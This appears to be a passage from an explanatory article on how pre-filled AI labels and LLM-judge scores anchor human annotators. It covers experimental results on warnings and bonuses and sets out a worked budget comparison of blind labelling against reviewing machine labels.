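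Warnings take little effort to give, but their effects vary. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute told some students that 20% of an AI's recommendations were wrong. These students misjudged 13% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 20% for students told that it was 80% correct and 29% for those told neither figure. The difference between the students told about the 20% error rate and those told neither figure was clear only in the second half of the assisted part. In a later experiment, a general warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. In a study by Akter and colleagues, analysts matched the model on 71.4% of labels after a warning about anchoring, only slightly less than the 73.4% without one.

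Extra pay has not helped much either, since bonuses made no clear difference in the emissions and knapsack experiments. Those bonuses were small, so a large bonus for each confirmed correction might still work. But it would also encourage people to change correct labels, unless they lost money for doing so.

### Correcting an automated judge

Many developers use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers, and ask people to correct its scores. They often give the judge these corrections as examples to learn from. An article on evaluation from the University of New Hampshire warns against this when people have seen the judge's score first, because their corrections feed the judge's own bias back to it. Dietz and colleagues call such uncritical acceptance the "rubber-stamp effect".

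Suppose a judge gives long answers 9 out of 10 when independent graders would give them 6. Reviewers who see the 9 lower it to 8. If the judge learns from these corrections, it will give an 8, which is still 2 points too high. Further rounds might reduce the error more, as in Hardt's model of retraining, if the reviewers keep a standard of their own. But the team can't use the reviewers' corrected scores to measure the bias that remains.

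The article supports its warning by citing experiments by Agudo and colleagues as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a wrong assessment. That overstates the result, since only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment endorsed the AI's wrong answer. But the case against using anchored corrections doesn't depend on complete agreement, because partial corrections also carry some of the bias.

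People who grade long answers blind, without any help, tend to be inconsistent and may overlook things when the criteria are complex. The article therefore recommends that experts decide which pieces of information an answer must contain and let a model search for them. For example, an expert could require summaries to mention the customer's refund request, and the model would check thousands of them. This way a person sets the standard, though the team should still check some of the model's searches blind.

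### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team has 5,000 minutes of annotators' time and 100,000 comments that a model has already labelled. Reviewing one of the model's labels takes half a minute, and labelling a comment blind takes a minute. By the blind standard, 23% of the comments are harmful, but the model marks 30% because it wrongly flags 10% of all comments and misses another 3%. Reviewers correct about half of these errors and add none, so 7% of their final labels are wrong and they mark 26% of the comments as harmful.

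For each mixed option in the table, one person labels some randomly chosen comments blind and another reviews the model's labels for the same comments. Each of these comments takes a minute and a half. The rest of the time goes to reviewing other comments. The last column uses the tuned estimate from *PPI++*.

| Comments labelled blind | Other comments reviewed | Total | Wrong labels left | Standard error of the harmful share |
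|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 700 | uncorrected, 3 points too high |
| 500 | 8,500 | 9,000 | 595 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 490 | 1.0 point |
| 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.4 points |

A team that only wants to know how many comments are harmful should spend its whole budget on blind labels and use the free machine labels to make the estimate more precise. Reviewing machine labels would add little. A team that needs many training examples could sensibly choose 1,000 blind labels. It would get 8,000 labelled comments instead of 10,000, but it could estimate that about 7% of its reviewed labels are wrong, with a standard error of 0.8 points. It could also use the same comments to measure how much seeing the machine label influences reviewers. Reviewed labels would match the model 94% of the time and blind labels 87%, a difference of 7 points.

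Once the team knows its reviewers' error rates, it could reduce the blind share to 500 in later rounds. It should increase the share again after changing the model, the guidelines or the reviewers, since the old rates may no longer apply.

The example assumes that blind labels are always right, which favours them. If blind annotators mislabelled 10% of comments, the reviewed labels would be cheaper and more accurate, and the team should prefer them for most training data. Pre-filled labels are also useful when finding an answer takes much longer than checking one. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that experts who extracted details of events from the news adopted 60% of an AI's suggestions and finished that step in 25% less time. Suggestions do not always save time, however. The analysts of school plans were no faster with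 ordinary suggestions than without them.

Pre-filled labels suit work where the remaining errors are easy to see or do little harm, such as a searchable archive or a first overview of some interviews. They are a poor choice for scoring the model that proposed them, even when they are more accurate than blind labels.
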